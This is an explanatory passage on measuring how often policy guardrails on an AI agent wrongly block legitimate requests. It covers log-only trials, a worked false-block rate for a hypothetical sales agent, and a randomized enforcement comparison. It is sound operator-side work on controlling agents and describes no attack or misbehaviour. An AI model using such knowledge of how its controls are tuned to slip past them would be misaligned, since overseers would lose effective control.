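An operator can estimate false blocks by running a policy in a log-only trial, which records what the policy would have decided but lets every request through. AWS AgentCore offers this as LOG_ONLY mode, and the operator switches to ENFORCE when satisfied with the results. Waxell's "warn" setting works much the same way. AWS's documentation gives no false-block rates from real use, so each operator has to measure its own.

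Suppose the sales agent sends 2,000 requests in a two-week trial, and the policy would have denied 60 of them. Somebody reads those 60 and judges 54 to be legitimate. If the other 1,940 requests were legitimate too, the false-block rate is

54 ÷ (1,940 + 54) ≈ 2.7%

The operator can also break the 54 down by rule. If 40 were short Bash commands, telling the agent to use Python might be enough. If the other 14 were long programs that merge tables, the operator might raise the length cap.

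A log-only trial offers no protection while it runs, so the operator should keep the sandbox on and test only the other rules this way. The trial also can't show how the agent would react to a denial. Denying the 40 Bash commands might delay the agent by a few seconds each time, while a single blocked merge could prevent it from producing a whole report. Rate limits are particularly hard to judge from a log because a real limit would make the agent wait and try again, which would change the timing of all its later requests.

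After the log-only trial, the operator could therefore enforce the policy on a random half of the agent's tasks and compare completion, time and cost between the two halves. The operator would need about 600 tasks in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 72.5% to 65.1%, the average loss on Boundary-Bench's solvable tasks.
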